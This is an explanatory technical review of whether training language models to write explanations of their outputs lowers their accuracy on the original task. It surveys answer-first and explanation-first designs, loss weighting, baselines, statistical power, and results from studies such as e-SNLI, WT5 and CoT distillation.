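# Does training a language model to explain its outputs make it worse at its original task?

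## How adding explanations could lower accuracy, and how the loss is measured

Fine-tuning takes a neural network that has already learned something general and trains it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for one job. Fine-tuning on labelled film reviews can turn a language model that has learned to continue text from the web into a classifier that outputs "positive" or "negative". Fine-tuning on purchase histories can turn it into a recommender, which outputs the items a customer is likely to want next. Each training example pairs an input with a target text, which is split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make each target token more probable given everything before it. It does this by minimising the loss, which is the negative logarithm of those probabilities, summed or averaged over the tokens.

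Developers often want a model that already does its job to explain its outputs as well. A shop may want a sentence under each recommendation, and a moderation team may want to know which words made a message unsafe. The obvious method is to fine-tune the model again on examples whose targets contain both an answer and an explanation. When one model produces both, researchers call it self-rationalization. This training may make the model worse at the job it already did, here called the original task. The loss is the drop in performance on that task caused by training the model to explain, measured against a stated baseline.

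Fine-tuning can damage unrelated abilities while leaving performance on the original task intact, and this can be mistaken for a loss caused by adding explanations. A comparison can also be too small to detect either kind of change, which can be mistaken for evidence that there was no loss. Whether the explanations are true is a separate question. Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) warn in *WT5?!*, an early study of self-rationalization, that such a model could produce a reasonable-sounding explanation that has little to do with how it reached its prediction.

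### Answer first or explanation first

Write x for the input, y for the answer and e for the explanation. A language model generates text from left to right, so one of the two has to come before the other. The probability of producing both splits accordingly:

Answer-first: p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y)

Explanation-first: p(e, y | x) = p(e | x) · p(y | x, e)

*Are Training Resources Insufficient?* (2021) calls these predict-then-explain and explain-then-predict. Both lines are identities of probability theory, so the choice between them would make no difference for a perfect model. Real models are imperfect and write one explanation at a time, so the order can affect their answers.

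*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) presents a dataset of sentence pairs with human-written explanations. In one pair, the first sentence describes an adult in black holding a stick, and the second describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The correct label is "contradiction", because holding a stick takes a hand. An answer-first model outputs the label before the reason, so a nonsensical reason can't change the label. An explanation-first model predicts the label from text that includes its explanation. If it starts by writing, say, that people can carry sticks on their backs, that mistake makes it more likely to predict "neutral".

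When a model explains before it answers, the probability of answer y to input x is a sum over every explanation e it might write, p(y | x) = Σ p(e | x) · p(y | x, e). In practice, the model samples one explanation and bases its answer on that. For example, with invented numbers, if a model writes a sound explanation 90% of the time and answers correctly after 95% of the sound ones and 40% of the faulty ones, its accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40, or 89.5%. That is better than a model that answers directly at 88% accuracy, but worse than one that does so at 91%. Explaining first can therefore help or hurt, depending on how often the explanation is faulty and how much a sound one improves accuracy.

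Having the model give its answer before its explanation prevents the explanation from lowering accuracy at run time. Training on explanations could still lower it, because the training changes the weights that produce the answer.

Some designs separate the label and the explanation further. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) put one prefix on the input to get a label and another to get an explanation, so neither text depends on the other. Narang and colleagues kept the answer-first order but used the word "explain" to turn on the explanation, so the same model can also return a label alone. For models like these, it matters whether the reported accuracy was measured with or without explanations.

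### Where a cost could come from

The most general way that adding explanations could lower accuracy is through shared weights. A model uses largely the same weights to explain an answer as to choose it, so an update that improves its explanations can make its answers worse. When a network loses earlier abilities this way while training on new data, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

One common precaution is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which limits how much training can change the model by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes the addition to a weight matrix W, with m rows and n columns, as a scaled product of two smaller matrices: A, with m rows and r columns, and B, with r rows and n columns, where r is far smaller than m or n. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 16, LoRA trains about 131,000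 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Removing the addition restores the original model exactly, because W never changes. The model's answers can still change while the addition is in place. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained with LoRA learned less of the new task than fully fine-tuned models, but also lost less of their earlier ability.

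The other precaution is a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · log [p(v) / q(v)]

The sum runs over the possible next tokens v, and the result is zero only when p and q agree everywhere. A developer adds a multiple of this quantity to the loss, where p comes from the model being trained and q from a frozen copy made before this training. If the old model gave two labels 80% and 20% and the new one gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.10 (in natural logarithms), which increases the loss. The penalty restrains the model only on the kinds of input for which it is computed during training.

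Even when the weights have room for both jobs, the loss may attend mostly to one of them. A general way to write the combined objective, and the one Hsieh and colleagues use, is

L = L_answer + λL_explanation

where λ is a number that the developer sets. At λ = 0 the model trains on answers alone. If each of the two losses is an average over its own tokens, λ = 1 gives them equal weight. Ordinary fine-tuning, however, joins answer and explanation into one text and averages over all of it, and then the lengths decide. Take a label of one token followed by an explanation of 40. The average over the 41 tokens is (1/41) · (L_answer + 40 · L_explanation). The developer has in effect chosen λ = 40, probably without meaning to, and the label supplies 1/41, or about 2.4%, of the tokens in the loss.

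Forty tokens is a realistic length for an explanation. In the commonsense question data used in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022), mean explanation length ranged from 29 to 62 tokens, depending on the type of explanation. The label's share of the tokens can also overstate its share of the loss. A blind guess among three labels adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the loss. The answer-first model of Camburu and colleagues reached a perplexity of 10.58 on its explanations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so each word added about 2.4. At those rates, the label accounts for closer to 1% of the total loss.

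The label's small share of the training loss does not lower accuracy by itself. If the updates that improve the explanation don't affect the label prediction, the model still learns the label. Accuracy can fall when learning the explanation and learning the label require conflicting changes to the same weights, because the explanation then has much more influence on the update.

Researchers have used weighting and averaging to keep long explanations from dominating the loss. Camburu and colleagues summed the explanation loss over words, which made it much larger than the label loss, so they weighted the label loss by α and the explanation loss by 1 − α. They tried nine values and kept α = 0.6, equivalent to λ of about 0.67 on their summed loss. *HF4Rec* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method for recommenders that predict a star rating and write a justification. It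 averages the explanation loss over the words of each explanation, so the loss does not grow with length. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a model to screen prompts for safety after a long written deliberation. They averaged the loss separately within the reasoning, the label, the cited evidence and the formatting, then combined the averages. They report that most of the benefit came from the separate averaging and that the exact weights mattered little.

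Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025) tested dilution most directly in *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on questions with written reasoning followed by a short answer. They computed the loss on every token in one condition and only on the answer tokens in another, with the same data and format. Answer-only training gave clearly higher answer accuracy for four of the five models and about equal accuracy for the fifth. However, it made the output format less reliable. On grade-school maths, the share of well-formed outputs from one 8-billion-parameter model fell from 99.8% to 59.1%. Their final method trains on all tokens first and then on the answer alone. Its reported gain of about 5% is in a composite score weighted 70% on accuracy and 30% on format, so it does not mean that accuracy rose by five points.

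Explanation-first models can also lose accuracy when the explanations they generate are faulty. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, measured this loss with two models. One wrote an explanation of a commonsense question, and the other used it to choose among three answers. The second model was right 84.84% of the time with explanations written by people, but 53.47% of the time with the first model's explanations. That 31-point gap is close to a worst case, because the second model received the explanation and answer choices without the question, so it had little else to help it recover from a bad explanation. A single explanation-first model still has the question when it answers.

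The last route is model selection, which involves no learning. Training produces many candidate models, from different settings and from checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), and the developer must choose one. The model with the best explanations may not have the best answers, so a developer who selects for explanations may lose accuracy. Narang and colleagues selected on validation accuracy, as did Ross and colleagues. Camburu and colleagues selected their answer-first model on label accuracy and their explanation-first model on the perplexity of its explanations, so differences between those two models partly reflect the different selection rules.

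There is also good reason to expect explanations to raise accuracy, because a label carries little information and an explanation can include the rule behind it. Hsieh and colleagues give the example of working out how much more carpet is needed for a room 11 feet by 15 when the owner already has 16 square feet. Given only the answer, 149, a small model would have to infer the method from many such cases, whereas the explanation gives the rule that area is length times width. In their experiments, a 220-million-parameter model scored 43.58% on a difficult inference test when trained on labels alone, and 49.58% when trained on labels and explanations under separate prefixes. The gain vanished when they joined the same explanations and labels into one sequence. Whether explanations raise or lower accuracy therefore has to be tested, and the result can depend on training details that a summary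 would leave out.

### Compared with what?

Researchers use two baselines to measure a drop in accuracy. The label-only baseline is the same model trained on the same examples without the explanations. The before-training baseline is the model before explanation training.

Suppose a general model scores 70% on a task before fine-tuning, 80% after fine-tuning on labels, and 78% after fine-tuning on labels with explanations. Training with explanations raised accuracy by eight points, two fewer than training on labels alone. Now suppose a company's deployed model scores 85%, having learned from far more data than the company can annotate with explanations. Further training on a small annotated set lowers its score to 81% with labels alone and to 82% with labels and explanations. Adding explanations helped by one point, but the model is still three points less accurate than it was before the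 further training.

The label-only comparison isolates the effect of the explanations. The before-training comparison measures the effect of the whole training run, including any harm from new data, a badly chosen learning rate or simply more training. Neither result can be calculated from the other without the third score. Most research on classifiers reports only the label-only comparison, which is reasonable because the models could not do the task before training. But the owner of a working model can't learn from that comparison whether the training would make the model less accurate than it already is.

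Models trained on the same examples can also differ in how often they see each one. Ross and colleagues gave their explaining models every example twice, once with the explanation and once without, because early trials went better that way. They suspected that the models otherwise overfitted to writing explanations. The label-only models got each example once. Both kinds trained until validation accuracy stopped improving, which reduces the difference in exposure but doesn't quite eliminate it.

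Classifiers are usually scored on accuracy. Recommenders produce a ranked list, and are usually scored on its top K places. Recall@K is the fraction of the items the user went on to choose that appear in those places. When the test holds back one item per user, each user scores 1 if that item is in the top K and 0 if it is not, and Recall@K is the average over users. NDCG@K (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also rewards placing the item high. A correct item at rank r adds 1/log₂(r + 1) to a total, which is then divided by the highest total any ordering could give. With one correct item, the score is 1 at rank 1, 0.5 at rank 3 and about 0.29 at rank 10. If a model moves the correct item from first place to third, its NDCG@10 therefore halves while its Recall@10 stays the same.

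Longer outputs can also make accuracy harder to measure, because a grading program has to find the answer in the text before marking it. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting answers from one model's solutions to maths problems, and measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A model that starts surrounding its answers with prose could therefore appear to lose accuracy even if its answers are just as good.

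### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no cost"

Papers on self-rationalization often conclude that adding explanations did not reduce accuracy, because the scores with and without them were close. The strength of that evidence depends on the size of the test set. A test set is a sample of possible questions, so a score on it includes some chance error, and the standard error is the typical size of that error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formulas. For accuracy p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 1.3 percentage points at 80% accuracy on 1,000 questions. If two such models are tested on separate samples, the standard error of the difference between their scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or about 1.8 points.

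Suppose the label-only model scores 80% and the explaining model scores 79%. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of that one-point drop, from a loss of about 4.5 points to a gain of about 2.5. The difference is not statistically significant, but the true loss may well be larger than a developer would accept.

Testing both models on the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because many questions are easy for both or hard for both, and that shared variation cancels. The remaining uncertainty depends on how often one model is right and the other wrong. If they disagree in this way on 100 of the 1,000 questions, with 55 going from right to wrong and 45 from wrong to right, accuracy drops by one point and the standard error of the difference falls to about one point. If explanation training had no effect, each disagreement would be a coin toss,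 and 55 or more losses would occur about 18% of the time, so a drop this size still can't be distinguished from chance. With ten times as many questions and the same proportions, there would be 550 losses and 450 gains, and chance would produce at least that many losses less than once in a thousand tries. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, built a test for model degradation on this reasoning and report that it can detect drops as small as 0.3%.

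Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real difference, and researchers usually want at least 80%. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated the smallest difference in accuracy from the best models of the time that common language benchmarks could detect with 80% power. It was 0.67 percentage points on a natural language inference benchmark of about 9,800 items and 5.26 points on one of 147 items.

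To support a claim that adding explanations doesn't lower accuracy, researchers have to choose in advance the largest drop they would accept, then show that the true drop is very probably smaller. Singh gives the number of questions this takes when the two models are equally accurate as ((1.645 + 0.842) · √d / m)², where d is the rate at which the models disagree and m is the largest acceptable drop. If the models disagree on 10% of items, ruling out a drop of two percentage points takes about 1,550 questions, and ruling out a drop of one point takes about 6,200. Singh studies compressed models, which stay close to their originals. Two models trained separately, one with explanations and one without, probably disagree more often, which would require larger tests.

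A model's answers can also change without changing its accuracy. Among 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, Singh found 145 in which both models had exactly the same accuracy. In 128 of those, the two models got different items right. Someone who relied on the original model's answers would notice the difference.

These figures concern the choice of test questions. Training results also vary by chance, because the order of the examples and other random settings differ from run to run. Adding test questions doesn't average out this variation, so the remedy is to train the model several times. Ross and colleagues trained five copies of each model for natural language inference and ten for commonsense questions, where they had fewer measures for telling a real effect from noise.

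## Classifiers trained to explain their labels, 2018 to 2023

Researchers first used text classifiers, most with fewer than a billion parameters, to test whether training a model to explain its outputs lowers its accuracy. These models are long out of date, but they were small enough to train twice, with and without explanations. Most of the early work used two tasks. On natural language inference, where a model judges how one sentence bears on another, adding explanations made almost no difference to accuracy. On multiple-choice questions about everyday life, adding them lowered the accuracy of one widely used model by four to six points, and the experiments do not fully explain the drop.

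### e-SNLI and the first comparison

Camburu and colleagues added explanations to the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), which holds 570,000 sentence pairs labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. More than 6,000 crowd workers wrote one explanation for every training pair and three for every test pair. Workers had to highlight the words that decided the label before explaining it. The researchers detected formulaic answers, such as "just because" one sentence "doesn't mean" the other, and had those pairs annotated again. They still scored about 10% of a sample of 1,000 explanations as wrong.

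The label-only model turned each sentence into a vector with an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network common before transformers. A small classifier then chose the label from the two vectors. The answer-first model added a second network that wrote an explanation from the same vectors, starting with the label. The classifier never read the explanation, so training on explanations could affect its choice of label only by changing the vectors.

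The label-only model averaged 84.01% accuracy on the test set and the answer-first model 83.96%, over five training runs each. The standard deviation between runs was about a quarter of a point. Accounting only for that variation, the answer-first model's true difference is between a loss of 0.4 points and a gain of 0.3. This is good evidence that any loss of accuracy was small for this model.

The model labeled 80 of the first 100 test pairs correctly, but only about 35% of its explanations for those 80 were correct. Camburu and colleagues then trained one network only to write explanations and had a second network choose the label from the explanation, without seeing the sentences. The better of two versions explained correctly 64% of the time, but its label accuracy was 81.71%, 2.3 points below the label-only model. The second network scored 96.83% on explanations written by people, so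 most of its errors came from the first network's explanations.

A further experiment separated the effect of explaining from the effect of writing any text at all. The researchers trained a control model whose extra network reproduced the input sentences instead of explaining them. They froze the sentence vectors from each model and used them for ten other tasks, such as judging the sentiment of reviews. Compared with the label-only model, the control was significantly worse on six tasks and better on two, while the explaining model was better on four and worse on one. Adding a writing task made the shared vectors somewhat less useful, but the content of the explanations seems to have more than offset this.

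### WT5 and the missing control

By 2020 researchers no longer had to build a separate network for the explanation. Google's T5 model, trained beforehand on a large collection of web text, handles every task by turning one text into another, so it classifies an input by writing the name of the label. Narang and colleagues used the same format to train T5 to write an explanation after the label, and called the result WT5, short for "Why, T5?".

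In an ordinary sentiment training example, the input is "sentiment:" followed by a film review, and the target is "negative". To add an explanation, the researchers put "explain" before the input and extend the target to "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Training can mix both kinds of example, so a developer with a million labels and a few hundred explanations can use all of them. At test time, the model writes the most probable token at each step, starting with the label.

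The version with 220 million parameters scored 90.9% on e-SNLI, 98.0% on film-review sentiment and 59.4% on CoS-E, which adds crowd-written explanations to a multiple-choice test called CommonsenseQA. The version with 11 billion parameters scored 92.3%, 99.0% and 82.7% on the same three tests. Several of these results were the best published at the time, but that alone doesn't show that learning to explain had no effect on accuracy.

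Narang and colleagues did not train matching models on labels alone, so their results don't show whether learning to explain affected WT5's accuracy. They compared WT5 with the best earlier results, most of which came from other kinds of model. The closest thing to a control is on a reading-comprehension test, where an earlier 11-billion-parameter T5 trained without explanations had an F1 score of 87.6 and WT5 had 86.6. The two models came from different training runs in different projects, so the one-point gap is weak evidence either way.

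In a more informative experiment, they retrained the larger model on all the labels but only a small fraction of the explanations. On both e-SNLI and CoS-E, accuracy stayed roughly constant even with only 100 explanations. A model trained on 100 explanations and thousands of labels is nearly a label-only model, so if learning to explain had lowered accuracy by several points, accuracy should have risen as they removed explanations. The scores fluctuated somewhat, so explaining could still have lowered accuracy slightly.

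Wiegreffe and colleagues ran the missing control for the smaller model, fine-tuning T5-base (220 million parameters) on each dataset with and without explanations. Adding explanations lowered the score on e-SNLI from 90.95% to 90.81%, in line with the 2018 result. On CoS-E, the score fell from 69.16% to 64.84% in version 1.0, which offers three answers per question, and from 61.75% to 55.61% in version 1.11, which offers five.

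The validation sets had only 950 and 1,221 questions. The drops would be about two and three standard errors even if the two models had been tested on separate samples of that size. But the scores come without any measure of variation between runs, and that variation may be large. Narang and colleagues had reported 59.4% for nominally the same explaining model on the five-choice questions, nearly four points above Wiegreffe and colleagues' score.

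The stopping rule may explain part of that difference. Narang and colleagues chose their checkpoint by accuracy, whereas Wiegreffe and colleagues trained until the validation loss stopped falling. Because the explanation accounts for most of that loss, they may have stopped at a point that was better for the explanations than for the answers.

### More tests on commonsense questions

Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, ran the same comparison and got nearly the same result. T5-base scored 69.5% on the three-choice version of CoS-E when trained on answers alone and 64.6% when trained to explain them as well. On ECQA, a later and more careful set of explanations for the five-choice questions, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 51.3%. The experiment was preliminary, with one model per condition, but two groups working separately found a drop of between four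 and five points on the same three-choice questions, which makes an accident of training less likely.

In a third condition, Yao and colleagues gave the model the human explanation as part of its input, both in training and at test time. Accuracy rose to 87.8% on CoS-E and 98.9% on ECQA. These gains are much larger than the losses, but a deployed model could not achieve them, because nobody writes an explanation of the right answer before the model has answered.

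The explanations also tend to reveal the answer. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated that a model could predict the answer from the explanation alone for about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI. This fits another result from Yao and colleagues, whose models, when given explanations, reached 87% on CoS-E and 98% on ECQA after training on only a tenth of the data. The models had mostly learned to look for the answer in the explanation. Without explanations at test time, their accuracy on ECQA averaged 36.0%, compared with 56.6% for models that had never been given them.

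Hase and colleagues are often cited for the opposite conclusion, since they report no trade-off between explaining and accuracy. They trained T5-base in four ways. Two used one prompt for the label and another for the explanation, with equal weight on the two losses, and two passed generated explanations to a separate classifier. The largest changes in accuracy were drops of 0.47 points on SNLI, where they used a tenth of the training data, and 2.10 points on the three-choice commonsense questions. Neither drop was statistically significant.

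The second result, a drop of 2.10 points with a reported p-value of 0.33, implies a standard error of about 2.1 points, assuming an ordinary two-sided test. The 95% confidence interval then runs from a loss of about 6.3 points to a gain of about 2.1, which easily includes the drops that the other two groups found. Separate prompts may well have reduced the loss, but this experiment was too small to show it.

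Some papers also claim outright gains. In *You Can Do Better! If You Elaborate the Reason When Making Prediction*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2021) trained an answering model and an explaining model together, with an extra loss that brought their predictions closer together. Their system scored 80.8% on the five-choice version of CoS-E, against 59.4% for the small WT5. But T5-base wrote only the explanations, while a stronger model, ALBERT-xxlarge, chose the answers, and the main comparison doesn't include an ALBERT trained on labels alone. Narang and colleagues list 83.7% as the best earlier score on CoS-E and credit it to the paper that introduced ALBERT. The gain over WT5 is therefore probably due to the choice of classifier, and it is not evidence that explaining helped.

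### Bad explanations as a cause

CoS-E's explanations are notoriously poor, so they are an obvious possible cause. Narang and colleagues found one question about what boys have, where the answer was "cooties" and the explanation was "american horror comedy film directed". Another asked what one fills with ink to print, and the explanation for "printer" was "health complications". When they showed raters 100 of the dataset's own explanations, a majority of raters accepted only 16 as supporting the answer, compared with 78 out of 100 for e-SNLI. Hase and colleagues note that about a fifth of the explanations in the later version of CoS-E come from a small set of duplicates unrelated to the question.

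Accuracy also fell where the explanations were better, although training a model to write nonsense after its answers could plausibly hurt the answers. Wiegreffe and colleagues saw none of these problems in version 1.0, but accuracy still fell by more than four points there. ECQA is a stronger case. In *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts* (Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues, 2021), raters gave its explanations an average plausibility of 71 out of 100, compared with 77 for e-SNLI. Yet accuracy fell by nearly six points on ECQA in Yao and colleagues' experiment, and hardly at all on e-SNLI in Wiegreffe and colleagues' experiment.

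Ross and colleagues tested whether the content of explanations matters. They used six models of 140 to 774 million parameters from three families, T5 and BART, which read one text and write another, and GPT-2, which only continues text. All six gave their answer before the explanation. For four of them, the researchers also varied the explanations, using 1,000 training examples each time. On language inference, they shuffled the explanations so that each sentence pair got one written for another pair. On ECQA, they compared explanations of why the right answer is right, explanations of why the other answers are wrong, and paragraphs that combine the two.

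The table gives the accuracy of the label-only model, then the change in percentage points when the model also learned to explain its labels. The changes have standard errors of 0.2 to 1.3 points.

| Model | Inference, labels only | Own explanations | Shuffled | ECQA, labels only | Why right | Combined | Why others wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 75.4 | +0.2 | −4.7 | 32.4 | 0.0 | −1.4 | −3.5 |
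| GPT-2 medium | 66.4 | +1.1 | −2.0 | 30.6 | +2.3 | +2.6 | +0.9 |
| BART-large | 84.6 | +1.1 | −0.6 | 48.3 | +2.2 | −2.3 | −4.1 |
| T5-large | 84.0 | +0.3 | −0.7 | 60.4 | +1.2 | +1.0 | −1.1 |

Shuffling the explanations turned a small gain into a loss for every model, although for the two largest the loss was within about two standard errors of zero. It is unsurprising that explanations work better when they fit the example. The ECQA columns are more surprising, because all three kinds of explanation are true and relevant. BART-large gained about two points from training on explanations of why the right answer is right, but lost four from training on explanations of why the others are wrong. GPT-2 medium gained from all three kinds.

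Length is a possible confounder here, since explanations of wrong answers average 60 tokens and explanations of right answers average 29. Ross and colleagues tried to rule this out by truncating the explanations of wrong answers to 96 tokens, the maximum length for right answers, and the losses remained. This is a weak control because most explanations of wrong answers were already under the limit, and the typical one was still about twice as long as the typical explanation of a right answer.

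Comparing datasets gives better evidence against explanation length as the cause of the drop in accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues counted an average of about 12 tokens per explanation in e-SNLI, 13 in the first version of CoS-E and 7 in the second. Accuracy fell by 0.1, 4.3 and 6.1 points respectively. If long explanations were causing the drops, the dataset with the shortest ones should not have had the largest drop.

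### Amount of data and size of model

The datasets also differ in size: SNLI has about 549,000 training pairs, while the commonsense datasets have fewer than 10,000 questions each. A model might therefore need a lot of data to learn both tasks at once. The results of Ross and colleagues count against this as a general explanation, because none of the four models in the table lost accuracy by learning to explain with only 1,000 inference examples.

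Besides overall accuracy, Ross and colleagues measured how much each model relied on spurious cues, patterns that happen to predict the label in the training data. In SNLI, for example, the word "sleeping" tends to appear with the label "contradiction". Learning to explain made the BART and GPT-2 models rely less on these cues when inference data was scarce. With more data, up to 100,000 examples, every model except BART-large and the two T5 models did worse on several of these tests if it had learned to explain. The T5 results were mixed.

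Training on explanations can make a model less reliable on unusual inputs without lowering its accuracy on the ordinary test set, so a developer who checks only that set could miss this kind of harm. T5-large trained on 1,000 examples gained 0.3 points on the ordinary test set but lost 1.1 points (standard error under 0.2) on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which judging by shared words gives the wrong answer. Across all the settings, changes in ordinary accuracy were only moderately correlated with changes on some of the harder tests.

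Ross and colleagues found that larger models within a family generally benefited more from explanations. In the table, BART-large gained more than BART-base on inference and from ECQA explanations of right answers, but lost more from the other two kinds of ECQA explanation. The pattern of larger models benefiting more did not hold across families.

Marasović and colleagues used larger models, but to ask whether a model could learn to explain its answers from very few examples. They fine-tuned on 48 examples and repeated each experiment on 60 random splits of the data. They left CoS-E out of their benchmark because they considered it too noisy. On ECQA, accuracy rose from 41.4% with about 200 million parameters to 65.9% with 2.8 billion, and the average plausibility of the explanations rose from 25.5 to 34.2 out of 100. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was given examples in its prompt instead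 of being fine-tuned. It was less accurate than the 2.8-billion-parameter model, at 60.6%, but its explanations were more plausible, at 45.1.

Larger models were better at both labeling and explaining, but these results don't show that training to explain harms labeling less as models grow. The main experiments include no models trained on the same 48 examples without explanations, and a label-only model would surely have improved with size too. For models above a billion parameters, the most direct evidence from this period is still the WT5 experiment, in which removing explanations made little difference.

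In the same paper, one model scored 40.7% on e-SNLI when the input ran the two sentences together without marking them, and 75.0% when the words "premise:" and "hypothesis:" stood before them. Both versions learned to explain, from the same number of examples. A small change in input format can therefore shift accuracy far more than any of the explanation effects above, at least with so little data.

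### Differences between the tasks and the training recipes

Language inference may have been an easy case for T5. Ross and colleagues used a different version of T5 because the standard models had already trained on the full SNLI dataset before anyone fine-tuned them to explain. A model that has already learned a task is less likely to get worse at it when it also trains on a second one. This can't explain the result of Camburu and colleagues, whose network learned inference from scratch, but that network had a separate classifier for the label.

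The form of the answer also differs. An inference model always chooses among the same three words. On the commonsense questions, the options change with each question, and T5 has to write out the answer the same way it writes an explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues count 6,387 different answer options across 7,610 training questions in the first version of CoS-E. It seems plausible that learning to write explanations interferes more with writing out these answers than with choosing among three fixed labels, though none of these studies tested this.

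The two results on ECQA are the hardest to reconcile. Yao and colleagues found a drop of 5.9 points with T5-base. Ross and colleagues found a change of +1.0 points, with a standard error of 0.9, using T5-large and what appears to be the same combined kind of explanation. Ross and colleagues' model was more than three times as large and had 1,000 training questions instead of about 7,600. It was also trained on a label-only copy of every question.

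No experiment varied those three things separately, but the early trials that led Ross and colleagues to add the copies are a reason to suspect the last one. The label-only copies continue to train the model on its original task in its original format, and they require no new annotation because the labels already exist. The drops on commonsense questions may therefore come more from training only on explanations than from explanations as such.

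## Explanations placed before or after the answer in training

Early experiments on classifiers mostly used explanations written by people. From about 2022, researchers turned more often to distillation, in which a small student model trains on text from a larger teacher. Students trained on a teacher's explanations often became more accurate. They might have learned to reason before answering, or they might have learned more about each example from an explanation than from a label alone. Putting the explanation after the answer separates these possibilities, because the model can't then use the explanation to reach its answer.

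### The same explanations in two positions

In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) found that small models do better when the explanation comes after the answer. (CoT stands for chain of thought, or reasoning written out in steps.) Another group reached the same finding at about the same time. The teacher model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, was given each training question with its correct answer and wrote an explanation averaging 36 tokens. The student models were Phi-1.5, Gemma-2B and the largest version of GPT-2, each with about two billion parameters or fewer.

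Wadhwa and colleagues trained each student on the answer alone, on the explanation followed by the answer, and on the answer followed by the explanation. They used three multiple-choice datasets. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, OpenBookQA (elementary science) has four, and QuaRel (comparisons, such as which of two surfaces is rougher) has two. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its last three columns show follow-up experiments with altered explanations.

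| Questions | Student | Answer only | Explanation before | Explanation after | Scrambled, before | Scrambled, after | 15 key tokens, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | GPT-2 | 63.11 | 67.20 | 70.92 | 34.56 | 69.56 | 71.30 |
| CommonsenseQA | Phi-1.5 | 67.77 | 70.83 | 72.56 | 19.37 | 72.19 | 74.82 |
| CommonsenseQA | Gemma-2B | 68.53 | 70.61 | 72.64 | 25.80 | 71.13 | 73.85 |
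| OpenBookQA | GPT-2 | 60.20 | 69.71 | 70.26 | 41.64 | 70.15 | 74.86 |
| OpenBookQA | Phi-1.5 | 56.81 | 63.49 | 72.49 | 38.81 | 69.51 | 71.54 |
| OpenBookQA | Gemma-2B | 58.15 | 65.85 | 68.93 | 35.17 | 67.28 | 68.13 |
| QuaRel | GPT-2 | 59.05 | 66.27 | 71.04 | 32.88 | 70.56 | 71.26 |
| QuaRel | Phi-1.5 | 76.82 | 79.99 | 81.36 | 45.28 | 81.01 | 82.69 |
| QuaRel | Gemma-2B | 73.39 | 74.90 | 78.16 | 20.52 | 76.50 | 79.03 |

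Compared with training on labels alone, putting explanations before the answer raised accuracy in all nine cases, by 5.0 points on average, and putting them after the answer raised it by 8.3 points on average. The test sets have between 500 and 1,140 questions, and Wadhwa and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs, so most of the nine differences between the two orders are too small to be strong evidence individually. But explanations after the answer did better in all nine cases, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

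By contrast, T5-base lost four to six points on CommonsenseQA when it learned to explain. The newer students were several times larger, trained on machine-written explanations, and answered with a single letter, whereas T5 had to write out the chosen option. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. The label-only baseline may also have been weak. Wadhwa and colleagues left most training settings at their defaults, and GPT-2 trained on answers alone got 59% on QuaRel, where guessing gets 50%.

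In the explanation-first condition, all the sample explanations in the teacher's prompt begin with a phrase like "The answer is B because", as do the teacher's explanations printed in the paper. A student trained on such text states a letter within its first few words, justifies it, and then repeats it. The experiment therefore compares two ways of stating an answer early and is weak evidence about reasoning that comes before an answer.

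### Scrambled, masked and shortened explanations

To find out what the students were learning, Wadhwa and colleagues scrambled the tokens within each explanation. Scrambling explanations that came after the answer barely reduced accuracy. GPT-2 scored 69.56% on CommonsenseQA with scrambled explanations, compared with 70.92% with intact ones. The loss was no more than three points in any of the nine cases, and every student still outperformed its counterpart trained only on labels.

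When the scrambled text came before the answer, GPT-2's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell to 34.56%, and the nine drops ranged from 25 to 54 points. On QuaRel, all three students scored below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because they often failed to give either letter. A related experiment supports this reading. When the researchers replaced most of the explanation with a mask token and put it before the answer, students often wrote mask tokens until they hit the length limit. So accuracy may have fallen more because students never reached the answer than because they reasoned badly.

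Masking also shows how much of the explanation a student needs in this experiment. Masking about a fifth of the tokens barely changed accuracy, whether the explanation came before or after the answer. With 60% masked, explanation-first students did worse than label-only ones. Answer-first students kept some of their gain until more than 60% of the tokens were masked, after which their accuracy matched the label-only baseline.

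Wadhwa and colleagues next kept only the 15 tokens of each explanation that scored highest on integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each token contributes to a model's output. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can pitch a baseball faster, these included "strength", "throw" and "faster". Students trained on the answer followed by these tokens did about as well as students trained on full sentences, and scrambling the tokens made little difference.

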